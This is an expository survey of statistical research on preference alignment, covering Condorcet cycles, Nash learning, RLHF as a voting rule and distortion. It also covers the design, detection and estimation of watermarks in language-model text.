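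In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever response in a pair the majority prefers. Su is one of the five authors. They proved that, if no pair of responses is exactly tied, such a model exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Without a cycle, the majority preferences rank the responses, and any scores that follow the ranking meet the requirement. The result covers every kind of reward model, including Bradley–Terry.

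They then asked how often cycles occur. In their simplest model, impartial culture, each labeller independently picks one of the $n!$ equally likely rankings of $n$ responses. With at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle is at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. The same holds for the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. A labeller picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The result requires the weights to stay between two fixed positive limits as $n$ grows.

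Liu and colleagues first defended impartial culture as reasonable for subjective questions, where opinions can vary widely. In the later version they call it strong and sometimes unrealistic, so they added the Luce model. They also acknowledge that labellers usually rank only a few responses. Cycles are much rarer with so few responses. Under impartial culture, three labellers ranking three responses produce a cycle only 1 time in 18.

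A more serious limitation is that the Luce model contains no lasting disagreement like that of the three voters. Under its formula, the share of the whole population that prefers response $i$ to response $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of $\ln \lambda_i$, so one reward model fits the population perfectly. Cycles appear because the theorem fixes the number of labellers while the number of responses grows, and when the population is closely split on many pairs, a small panel's majority will often differ from the population's by chance. If the weights differ, a large enough panel would remove the cycles among any fixed set of responses.

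The theorem therefore shows that small panels give inconsistent majorities, not that reward models fail for human preferences in general. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes the broader claim, citing the theorem as showing that reward-based alignment is "statistically fragile under general preferences". Cycles do occur in real preferences, and Liu and colleagues cite one in a large electorate. But how common they are among responses to prompts is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

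### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced, avoids rewards altogether. Developers train a preference model that estimates $P(y \succ y')$, the share of people who prefer response $y$ to response $y'$. Two policies then play a game in which each tries to produce the response that people prefer:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

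Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the average preference for a response from $\pi$ over one from $\pi'$. At the equilibrium, no opponent can beat the policy more than half the time.

In the three-voter cycle, let the policy produce A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its win rate is

- $\tfrac12 + \tfrac16(c-b)$ against an opponent that always produces A,
- $\tfrac12 + \tfrac16(a-c)$ against one that always produces B,
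- $\tfrac12 + \tfrac16(b-a)$ against one that always produces C.

These are all at least one half only if $c \ge b$, $a \ge c$ and $b \ge a$, so $a$, $b$ and $c$ must each be one third.

But if there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, Nash learning always produces that response. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them with 53, 52 and 51 percent. The model then gives only the fourth response, although nearly half of people prefer the alternative in each comparison. With only two responses and no tie, Nash learning always produces the majority's choice.

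Liu and colleagues proved that, with no ties and a KL penalty close to zero, Nash learning mixes several responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. Under the Luce model, a winner becomes less likely as the number of responses $n$ grows, but slowly. With three labellers, its probability falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about ten times less likely. This decline also depends on the panel of labellers being small. In a large population with unequal weights, the response with the highest weight is a Condorcet winner, and Nash learning collapses onto it.

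Mixing responses can still leave some views out. In another of their examples, four responses form a cycle, but the equilibrium gives a probability of one third to each of three and zero to the fourth. Two thirds of people prefer the fourth response to one of the other three.

The March 2025 version of the paper also contains a training algorithm, Nash Rejection Sampling. With a KL penalty of weight β on both players, the opponent's best reply to π is

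$$\pi'(y') \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, \exp\!\big(-P(\pi \succ y')/\beta\big)$$

These are the reference model's responses, reweighted towards those that do well against π. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of responses from the current policy.
2. Draw candidate replies from the reference model and estimate how often the policy beats each one.
3. Keep some candidates at random, so that the ones kept are samples from the opponent's best reply.
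4. Reward each of the policy's responses according to how often people would prefer it to the samples, and update the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Other Nash learning methods repeatedly solve one optimisation problem inside another, whereas this one needs a single loop.

However, the paper reverses the test in step 3. To sample correctly, the algorithm must keep a candidate with probability $\exp(-P(\pi \succ y')/\beta)$, which favours strong opponents. The printed test keeps it with probability $1 - \exp(-P(\pi \succ y')/\beta)$, which favours weak ones. The mistake also makes the method look efficient. At β = 0.1, the printed test keeps over 99 percent of the candidates that the policy beats half the time, while the correct test keeps fewer than 1 percent.

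Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on 2,048 prompts, and the trained model beat the original in 60.55 percent of comparisons. This result does not show an advantage over RLHF. If the code used the test as printed in the paper, the model also trained against the wrong opponents. The later version of the paper, which the *Annals of Statistics* accepted, leaves out the algorithm.

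### Smith consistency and the limits of the game

Even when there is no Condorcet winner, we can say which responses a policy should avoid. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which each member beats every response outside the group by majority. If we add a response D to the three-voter cycle and every voter ranks it last, the Smith set is A, B and C. A method is Smith consistent if it only produces responses from the Smith set.

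Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, with Su again among the authors, asked which games have this property. They replaced the payoff $P(y \succ y')$ with a function $\Psi$ of it. If $\Psi$ is continuous at one half, the game is Smith consistent exactly when

$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12) \quad \text{and} \quad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \text{ for } t < \tfrac12$$

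The first condition makes the game symmetric, so neither player has an advantage, and the second makes losing a majority vote worse than a tie. Ordinary Nash learning, with $\Psi(t) = t$, satisfies both. The log-odds payoff $\ln\big(t/(1-t)\big)$ also satisfies them. It equals the reward difference when the Bradley–Terry model holds, so it generalises RLHF.

A preference model can meet these conditions even if it badly misjudges the size of a majority. To find a Condorcet winner, it only has to identify which response the majority prefers in each pair. Smith consistency also requires the model's estimates for $y$ over $y'$ and for $y'$ over $y$ to add up to one, and Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee this.

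Preference matching is harder. If 70 percent of people prefer A to B, A is the Condorcet winner, so a Smith-consistent game always produces A and cannot produce the 70/30 mixture. Shi and colleagues proved that even without requiring Smith consistency, no smooth payoff that developers can learn from pairwise preferences guarantees a single equilibrium that matches those preferences. This remains true when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

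The proof covers only games with no further terms, so it does not rule out adding the entropy term from preference matching. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the payoff is the log-odds, and each player also receives the entropy of its own policy, then the payoff splits into one player's average reward minus the other's. Each player therefore separately maximises average reward plus entropy, and the preference-matching policy is the unique solution. This again assumes that a single reward model fits.

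### Why RLHF works despite failing voting tests

RLHF fails several standard tests from voting theory, because its reward model ranks responses by their average win rate against the others, a rule called the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero et al., 2025) gives an example in which two people prefer red to green to blue, and three prefer blue to red to green. Three of the five people rank blue first, so it beats each of the other colours by majority. But across everyone's pairwise comparisons, red wins 7 and blue wins 6, so RLHF gives red the highest reward. Red is still a defensible choice, since everyone ranks it first or second.

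The five researchers who proved the theorem on Condorcet cycles asked in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) why RLHF works well in practice if it fails such tests. They assume that exactly one labeller judges each pair of responses, since paying two would double the cost. Every preference in the data is then 0 or 100 percent, and a response's average win rate depends only on how many others it beats. A Condorcet winner beats all of them, so it gets the highest reward.

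They also propose a small change for data with several labellers per pair. Developers replace the individual votes with one majority verdict and minimise

$$-\sum_{i \ne j} \mathbf{1}\big[P(y_i \succ y_j) > \tfrac12\big]\, \ln \sigma\big(r(y_i) - r(y_j)\big)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the majority prefers $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. The learned rewards then rank responses by their number of majority wins, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule.

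| Test | RLHF in general | RLHF, one labeller per pair | RLHF on majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto: a unanimous preference decides the order of two responses | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Majority: the first choice of over half the labellers ranks first | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Pairwise majority: if the majorities form a ranking, the rewards follow it | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Condorcet: a Condorcet winner ranks first | Fails | Passes | Passes |

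The one-labeller result only weakly explains RLHF's success, because each "majority" in the data is one person's opinion. If 51 percent of people prefer A to B, a single labeller picked at random will still choose B 49 percent of the time. RLHF then matches the preferences in its data, but those may not be what most people want.

Majority verdicts also turn both a 51/49 split and a 99/1 split into 100/0, so the rewards no longer reflect how many people disagree. This makes preference matching, a goal of the same research group, impossible. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that the method would need many more labellers and much more data.

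They then propose three criteria for a policy whose probabilities are proportional to $e^r$. Standard RLHF reward modelling meets two of them. It matches preferences whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds, and it gives equal probability to responses that are interchangeable in the data. It fails the third, group preference matching, which requires developers to divide labellers into groups that each fit a Bradley–Terry model, find the matching policy for each group and average these policies, weighted by group size.

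The answer depends on how developers divide the labellers, although Xiao and colleagues state that it does not. Suppose that two labellers rank A over B over C and two rank C over B over A. If they are treated as one group, they split evenly on every pair, so each response gets one third. If they are divided into two like-minded groups, A and C get one half each and B gets nothing. Xiao and colleagues also suggest a practical version that gives each response the share of labellers who rank it first. This avoids the ambiguity but also gives B nothing. With the rewards in Zhong and colleagues' example, maximizing egalitarian welfare for the same four people would mean choosing B every time. More data would not settle which answer is right, since the rules are based on different ideas of fairness.

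### How much average benefit is lost

Another way to judge these methods is by how much they benefit users on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang introduced a measure of this, called distortion, in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). They assume that each user has their own utilities and follows their own Bradley–Terry model, preferring $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(s \times \text{utility gap})$, where $s$ measures how closely choices follow utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

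Some loss of average utility is unavoidable because comparisons hide how strongly people feel. Suppose that 60 percent of users get a utility of 0.3 from A and 0 from B, while 40 percent get 0 from A and 1 from B. With $s = 10$, both groups choose their favourite almost every time, and A wins 57 percent of comparisons. Nash learning and RLHF without a KL penalty both always produce A, for an average utility of 0.18. Always producing B would achieve 0.4, 2.2 times as much.

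Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of Nash learning is at most about $s/2$, and that no method using such comparisons can guarantee less. RLHF does worse even without a KL limit. When the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) explains that, in the worst cases, the data seldom compare the responses the policy must choose between with each other. They mostly compare them with responses that the reference model rarely produces, so the reward model learns little about which choice is better. Nash learning instead compares the permitted policies directly.

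In the 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao worked out how much this mismatch increases distortion. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The four analysed a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards and found that distortion grows roughly as $s \times B$ for a typical range of KL penalties. Here $B$ is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. If a response is 150 times as common in the data as in the reference model's output, $B$ is at least 5. When the two distributions are the same, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

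Nash learning keeps its advantage in the worst case, though part of the evidence depends on the choice of benchmark. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that the $s/2$ guarantee holds for any reference model and any KL penalty. The paper compares the Nash learning policy with the best policy that is no further from the reference model. Gölz and colleagues had rejected this kind of benchmark because a method that returned the reference model unchanged would get a perfect score.

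The reply implies that the source of the comparisons matters more to developers than the choice between RLHF and Nash learning might suggest. In the standard procedure, labellers compare responses from the same model that later serves as the reference, so there is little mismatch. Developers who reuse a public dataset of other models' responses save money on labelling but risk a larger mismatch.

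## Detecting watermarked text

The alignment methods above change the probability of each response, but a watermark can leave those probabilities alone and change only how the model draws from them. Normally a computer draws each token using random numbers and then discards them. To add a watermark, a developer replaces them with pseudorandom numbers generated from a secret key. Anyone who has the key can later reconstruct these numbers and compare them with the tokens.

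### How the mark enters the text

Su and his coauthors have mostly studied the Gumbel-max watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed while working at OpenAI. At each step, a cryptographic hash function takes the secret key and the last few tokens (five, for example) and produces a number between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. If the model gives token $w$ the probability $P_w$ and the hash function gives it the number $U_w$, the model outputs the token with the largest value of

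$$\frac{\ln U_w}{P_w}$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If their numbers are 0.6 and 0.5, the values are −0.73 and −2.31, so the model outputs the first token. If the numbers are 0.2 and 0.9, the values are −2.30 and −0.35, and it outputs the second.

Over many draws, the model still chooses the first token exactly 70 percent of the time. The quantity $-\ln U_w/P_w$ behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate $P_w$, and the model outputs the token whose event comes first. Because the rates add up to 1, each token $w$ is chosen with probability $P_w$. Statisticians call a watermark unbiased when it preserves the token probabilities in this way.

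The inverse-transform watermark is also unbiased. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end in a shuffled order, generates a single pseudorandom number, and outputs the token whose segment contains that number. The green-list watermark splits the vocabulary pseudorandomly into green and red tokens and makes the green ones more likely, so it changes the distribution of the model's output.

### Testing for the mark

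A detector has the text and the key but usually not the prompt, so it cannot compute the probabilities the model assigned. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using a pivot, a quantity whose distribution in unmarked text is known exactly. Su is one of its five authors, and the *Annals of Statistics* published it in 2025.

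For the Gumbel-max watermark, the pivot $Y$ is the pseudorandom number belonging to the token that appears in the text. A person who doesn't have the key cannot favour tokens with high numbers, so in unmarked text $Y$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In marked text, its distribution is

$$\mathbb{P}(Y \le r) = \sum_w P_w\, r^{1/P_w}$$

This is never more than $r$, so $Y$ tends to be higher than in unmarked text. The detector converts each pivot into a score $h(Y)$, adds up the scores of all $n$ tokens and reports a watermark if the total exceeds

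$$n\,\mathbb{E}_0[h(Y)] + z\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{Var}_0[h(Y)]}$$

The subscript 0 refers to unmarked text, and $z$ sets the rate of false alarms. For a rate of 1 percent, $z$ is about 2.33.

Aaronson's score is $-\ln(1-Y)$, which has mean 1 and variance 1 in unmarked text. If the model chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step, $Y$ in marked text is the larger of two random numbers, and the average score is 1.5. Over 100 tokens, unmarked text has an expected total of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, while marked text has an expected total of 150, five standard deviations higher. A detector with a threshold of 123 would miss fewer than 1 in 100 such marked texts.

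The signal weakens quickly as the model becomes more certain of the next token, so factual or formulaic text is hard to mark. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the average score in marked text is only 1.26, and a shift of five standard deviations takes about 380 tokens. If the model is certain, the formula above reduces to $r$ and the token carries no signal. Li and colleagues recorded almost 5,000 steps from ChatGPT-3.5, and in nearly 30 percent of them the top token had a probability above 0.99.

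The false-alarm rate does not depend on how a person writes. This is an advantage over classifiers that detect a machine-like style, which can wrongly flag people writing in a second language. But even if the rate is accurately set at 1 percent, a teacher who checks 300 essays written without AI will flag three of them on average. A stricter threshold reduces this number, but detection then requires longer texts.

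### Choosing the score

Any increasing function of $Y$ could serve as the score. Aaronson's is one choice, and other researchers had used $\ln Y$. Li and colleagues compare scores by how fast the chance of missing a marked text shrinks as the text gets longer. For a class $\mathcal{P}$ of next-token distributions, this chance falls at least as fast as $e^{-nR}$, where

$$R_{\mathcal{P}}(h) = -\inf_{\theta \ge 0}\; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \Big(\theta\,\mathbb{E}_0[h(Y)] + \ln \mathbb{E}_{1,P}\big[e^{-\theta h(Y)}\big]\Big)$$

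and the subscript 1 refers to marked text. They call $R$ the class-dependent efficiency. It measures a score by its performance on the least favourable distribution in the class. If the class includes distributions that put all the probability on one token, every score has an efficiency of zero, so they assume that no token has a probability above $1 - \Delta$.

The best score is the one with the highest efficiency, which makes the choice a minimax problem. Such problems are often intractable, but here the hardest case for any increasing score is always the most concentrated distribution the class allows. When Δ is 0.1, that is a 90/10 split between two tokens. The optimal score is the log-likelihood ratio for this hardest case, which for Δ below one half is

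$$h(r) = \ln\!\Big(r^{\Delta/(1-\Delta)} + r^{(1-\Delta)/\Delta}\Big)$$

Working out the efficiency for two values of Δ gives:

| Score | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal score for that Δ | 0.0288 | 0.307 |
| Aaronson's $-\ln(1-Y)$ | 0.0265 | 0.132 |
| $\ln Y$ | 0.0181 | 0.307 |

The number of tokens needed for a given miss rate is roughly proportional to $1/R$. The optimal score therefore needs about 8 percent fewer tokens than Aaronson's when Δ is 0.1, and 57 percent fewer when Δ is 0.5, where the optimal score is equivalent to $\ln Y$. Aaronson's score needs fewer tokens than $\ln Y$ when Δ is below about 0.178, and more when Δ is above it. In 57 percent of the ChatGPT-3.5 steps, the top token's probability was above 0.82, the limit corresponding to a Δ of 0.178, which helps explain why Aaronson's score usually beat $\ln Y$ in earlier experiments.

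Li and colleagues tested the scores on two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B. The false alarm rate mostly stayed between 4 and 6 percent, against a target of 5 percent, and the optimal score missed the fewest marked texts. However, its user has to pick Δ in advance, and real text is rarely as unfavourable as the worst case it is designed for. In the group's next study, the optimal score was only slightly better than Aaronson's on unedited, fairly predictable text, and worse after random edits.

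### Edited text

People usually edit a model's text before they use it. Changing one token also alters the pivots that the detector computes for the next few, because the hash function takes the preceding tokens as input. If it uses the previous five, one change can spoil six pivots. In one test on 400-token texts, replacing 5 percent of the tokens with synonyms reduced the detection rate from 87.8 to 64.7 percent.

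Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, treat an edited text as a mixture. A fraction ε of the pivots still carry the signal, and the rest behave like those of unmarked text. A sum adds the noise from all the spoiled pivots to the signal from the few intact ones. Their alternative, a truncated goodness-of-fit test, looks for the part of the distribution where the text departs most from what chance would produce. It converts each pivot into a p-value, $1 - Y$, and calculates the share $F_n(r)$ of p-values that are no larger than $r$. In one version of the test, the statistic is the maximum over $r$ of

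$$\frac{n\,\big(F_n(r) - r\big)^2}{2\,r\,(1-r)}$$

The truncated test counts only an excess of small p-values, not a shortage. It also ignores the very smallest p-values, because a single outlier could otherwise dominate the result.

Suppose 12 of 400 tokens have p-values below 0.01, where chance would produce about 4. That excess is 4 standard deviations. The 8 extra tokens add only about 37 to Aaronson's total, or 1.9 standard deviations, which is below the threshold for a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The goodness-of-fit test has a higher threshold because it searches many values of $r$, but it can still detect a signal concentrated in a few tokens, which a sum over all tokens dilutes. Predictable text produces such signals. When the model gives one token a 99 percent probability, the watermark shows mainly in the rare cases where the model outputs a different token, whose number is then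 usually very close to 1.

To compare the two approaches in theory, Li and colleagues let the intact fraction shrink as $n^{-p}$ and the model's uncertainty Δ shrink as $n^{-q}$. They proved that detection is possible if $q + 2p < 1$ and impossible if $q + 2p > 1$. The truncated test works whenever detection is possible and doesn't require the values of $p$ or $q$, whereas nearly all summed scores fail once $q + p > \tfrac12$. For example, if a tenth of the pivots in a 10,000-token text are intact, then, ignoring constants, a summed score works only if Δ is above 10 percent, while the truncated test works if Δ is above 1 percent.

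The truncated test's practical advantage depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of 0.1, with 400 unedited tokens and 1 percent false alarms, the best truncated test missed about 30 percent of marked texts, while the summed scores missed about 60 percent. At 0.7, nearly all the methods missed about 1 percent with only 50 tokens. In another experiment, on poems, the truncated test tolerated only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points more random editing than Aaronson's score. The truncated test is therefore most useful for predictable text, where detection is hardest.

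### Removing the bias of green lists

With Gumbel-max, the same few preceding tokens always produce the same pseudorandom numbers, which can make a model repeat itself. A green-list watermark allows fresh randomness at every step but distorts the model's probabilities. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (Xie, Li, Su and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that removes the distortion and keeps the randomness.

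At each step, the model adds up the probabilities of the green tokens to get $P_G$. The key supplies a pseudorandom number ζ between 0 and 1. If ζ is at most $P_G$, the model draws a green token, and otherwise it draws a red one. Within each color, it draws tokens in proportion to their original probabilities. Since ζ falls below $P_G$ with probability $P_G$, every token keeps its original probability. This construction, called maximal coupling, also makes speculative sampling exact.

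Counting green tokens would not detect this watermark, because they are no more common than in unmarked text. Instead, the watermark makes a token's colour depend on ζ. If $P_G$ is 0.6, green tokens in marked text always have a ζ below 0.6, with an average of 0.3, while red tokens average 0.8. In unmarked text, ζ averages 0.5 for both. The detector therefore adds up ζ for green tokens and $1-\zeta$ for red ones, and checks whether the total is significantly lower than the 0.5 per token expected in unmarked text.

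Xie and colleagues tested the method on Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, with 200 questions from each of two datasets. On financial questions, with a hash of the last two tokens and a 1 percent false alarm rate, it detected 97.5 percent of marked answers. Gumbel-max detected 95 percent, and the ordinary green list, with a mild boost for green tokens, detected 65.5 percent. After paraphrasing, however, Gumbel-max detected 93 percent and the new method 84 percent.

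The evidence on text quality is weaker. On a similarity scale where 1 means that marked and unmarked answers have the same meaning, the new method scored 0.80, the ordinary green list 0.82 and Gumbel-max 0.77. Removing the bias made the mark much easier to detect than with the mild green list, but did not bring the answers closer in meaning to the unmarked ones.

In the same experiments, a goodness-of-fit test called higher criticism did worse than the sum on financial answers averaging 370 scored tokens, although in theory it has the same advantage over sums for this watermark as for Gumbel-max. The sum detected 95 percent of the watermarked answers and higher criticism 91 percent. After random edits, the sum detected 83 percent and higher criticism 62.5 percent. Xie and colleagues explain that higher criticism sometimes takes large values by chance in short unmarked texts, so the detection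 threshold has to be higher. The kind of signal may also matter, since this watermark shifts many values moderately and produces few extreme ones.

### Estimating how much of a text is marked

A university that allows students to use AI for a tenth of an essay, but not for all of it, would need to know how much of the text is watermarked. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), with Su as a senior author, show in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* that this share cannot be determined from the pivots for ordinary green lists. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 60 percent of a text's tokens are green. The whole text could come from a watermarked model that outputs green tokens 60 percent of the time, or a quarter of it could come from one that outputs them 90 percent of the time. Longer texts don't help, because both explanations predict the same data.

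With Gumbel-max, the share of marked tokens in a text can be estimated because marked tokens rarely have pivots near zero. Among 10,000 unmarked tokens, about 100 would have a pivot below 0.01. If a text of that length has only 40, roughly 60 percent of it is marked. This estimate works well if the model was choosing between evenly matched tokens. With 90/10 choices, marked text has 54 percent as many of these low pivots as unmarked text, so the method would report less than half the true share.

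Li and colleagues correct for this by measuring the distribution of pivots in marked text from a similar open model. They weight all the pivots, not only the lowest, to make the estimate as precise as possible. They prove that no other estimator based on pivots can do substantially better if the comparison distribution is accurate. But if the comparison model spreads probability more evenly across tokens than the model that generated the text, the method will underestimate the share.

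In tests on OPT-1.3B with news text and a temperature of 1, the average error was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 25.4 for a method that labels each token separately. At a temperature of 0.7, the errors were 3.9 and 12.3 points. The smallest errors seem to come from pooling many texts. By the paper's formula, the standard error for a single 500-token text that is half watermarked is about 7 points, even if every choice is between two equally likely tokens.

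The estimate also measures the share of intact pivots, not the share of words that a model wrote. If a student changes one token in twenty and the hash for each token uses the five tokens before it, up to 30 percent of the pivots can lose their signal. A university that treated the share of lost pivots as the share of the text the student wrote would overstate the student's contribution.

### Deployment and legal duties

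All these tests require the secret key, so outsiders need the developer to share it or run the check. The tests can detect text only from models whose developers added a watermark, and rewriting the text weakens the signal. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

Some laws now require marking of synthetic text. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers must mark such text in a machine-readable way that makes it detectable, as far as is technically feasible. This duty was originally due to start in August 2026. The article does not prescribe a statistical watermark. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 promoted watermarking standards, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

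The best-known deployment is SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google built into its Gemini chatbot and that Google DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in 2024. It chooses tokens by a different method, tournament sampling, and has its own scoring functions. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI implemented Gumbel-max internally, but they rely on a talk Aaronson gave in 2023, and an internal implementation does not mean that ChatGPT's public output is watermarked. None of the four papers from Su's group discussed here names a deployed detector that uses its rules.

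*Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025), by Cai, Li, Long, Su and Wen, deals with repeated pseudorandom numbers, which violate the independence that the earlier theory assumes. Li, Wen, Su and others have also designed a watermark, textGrain, which they call "entropy-calibrated". *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) examines whether summed scores can still detect it optimally.
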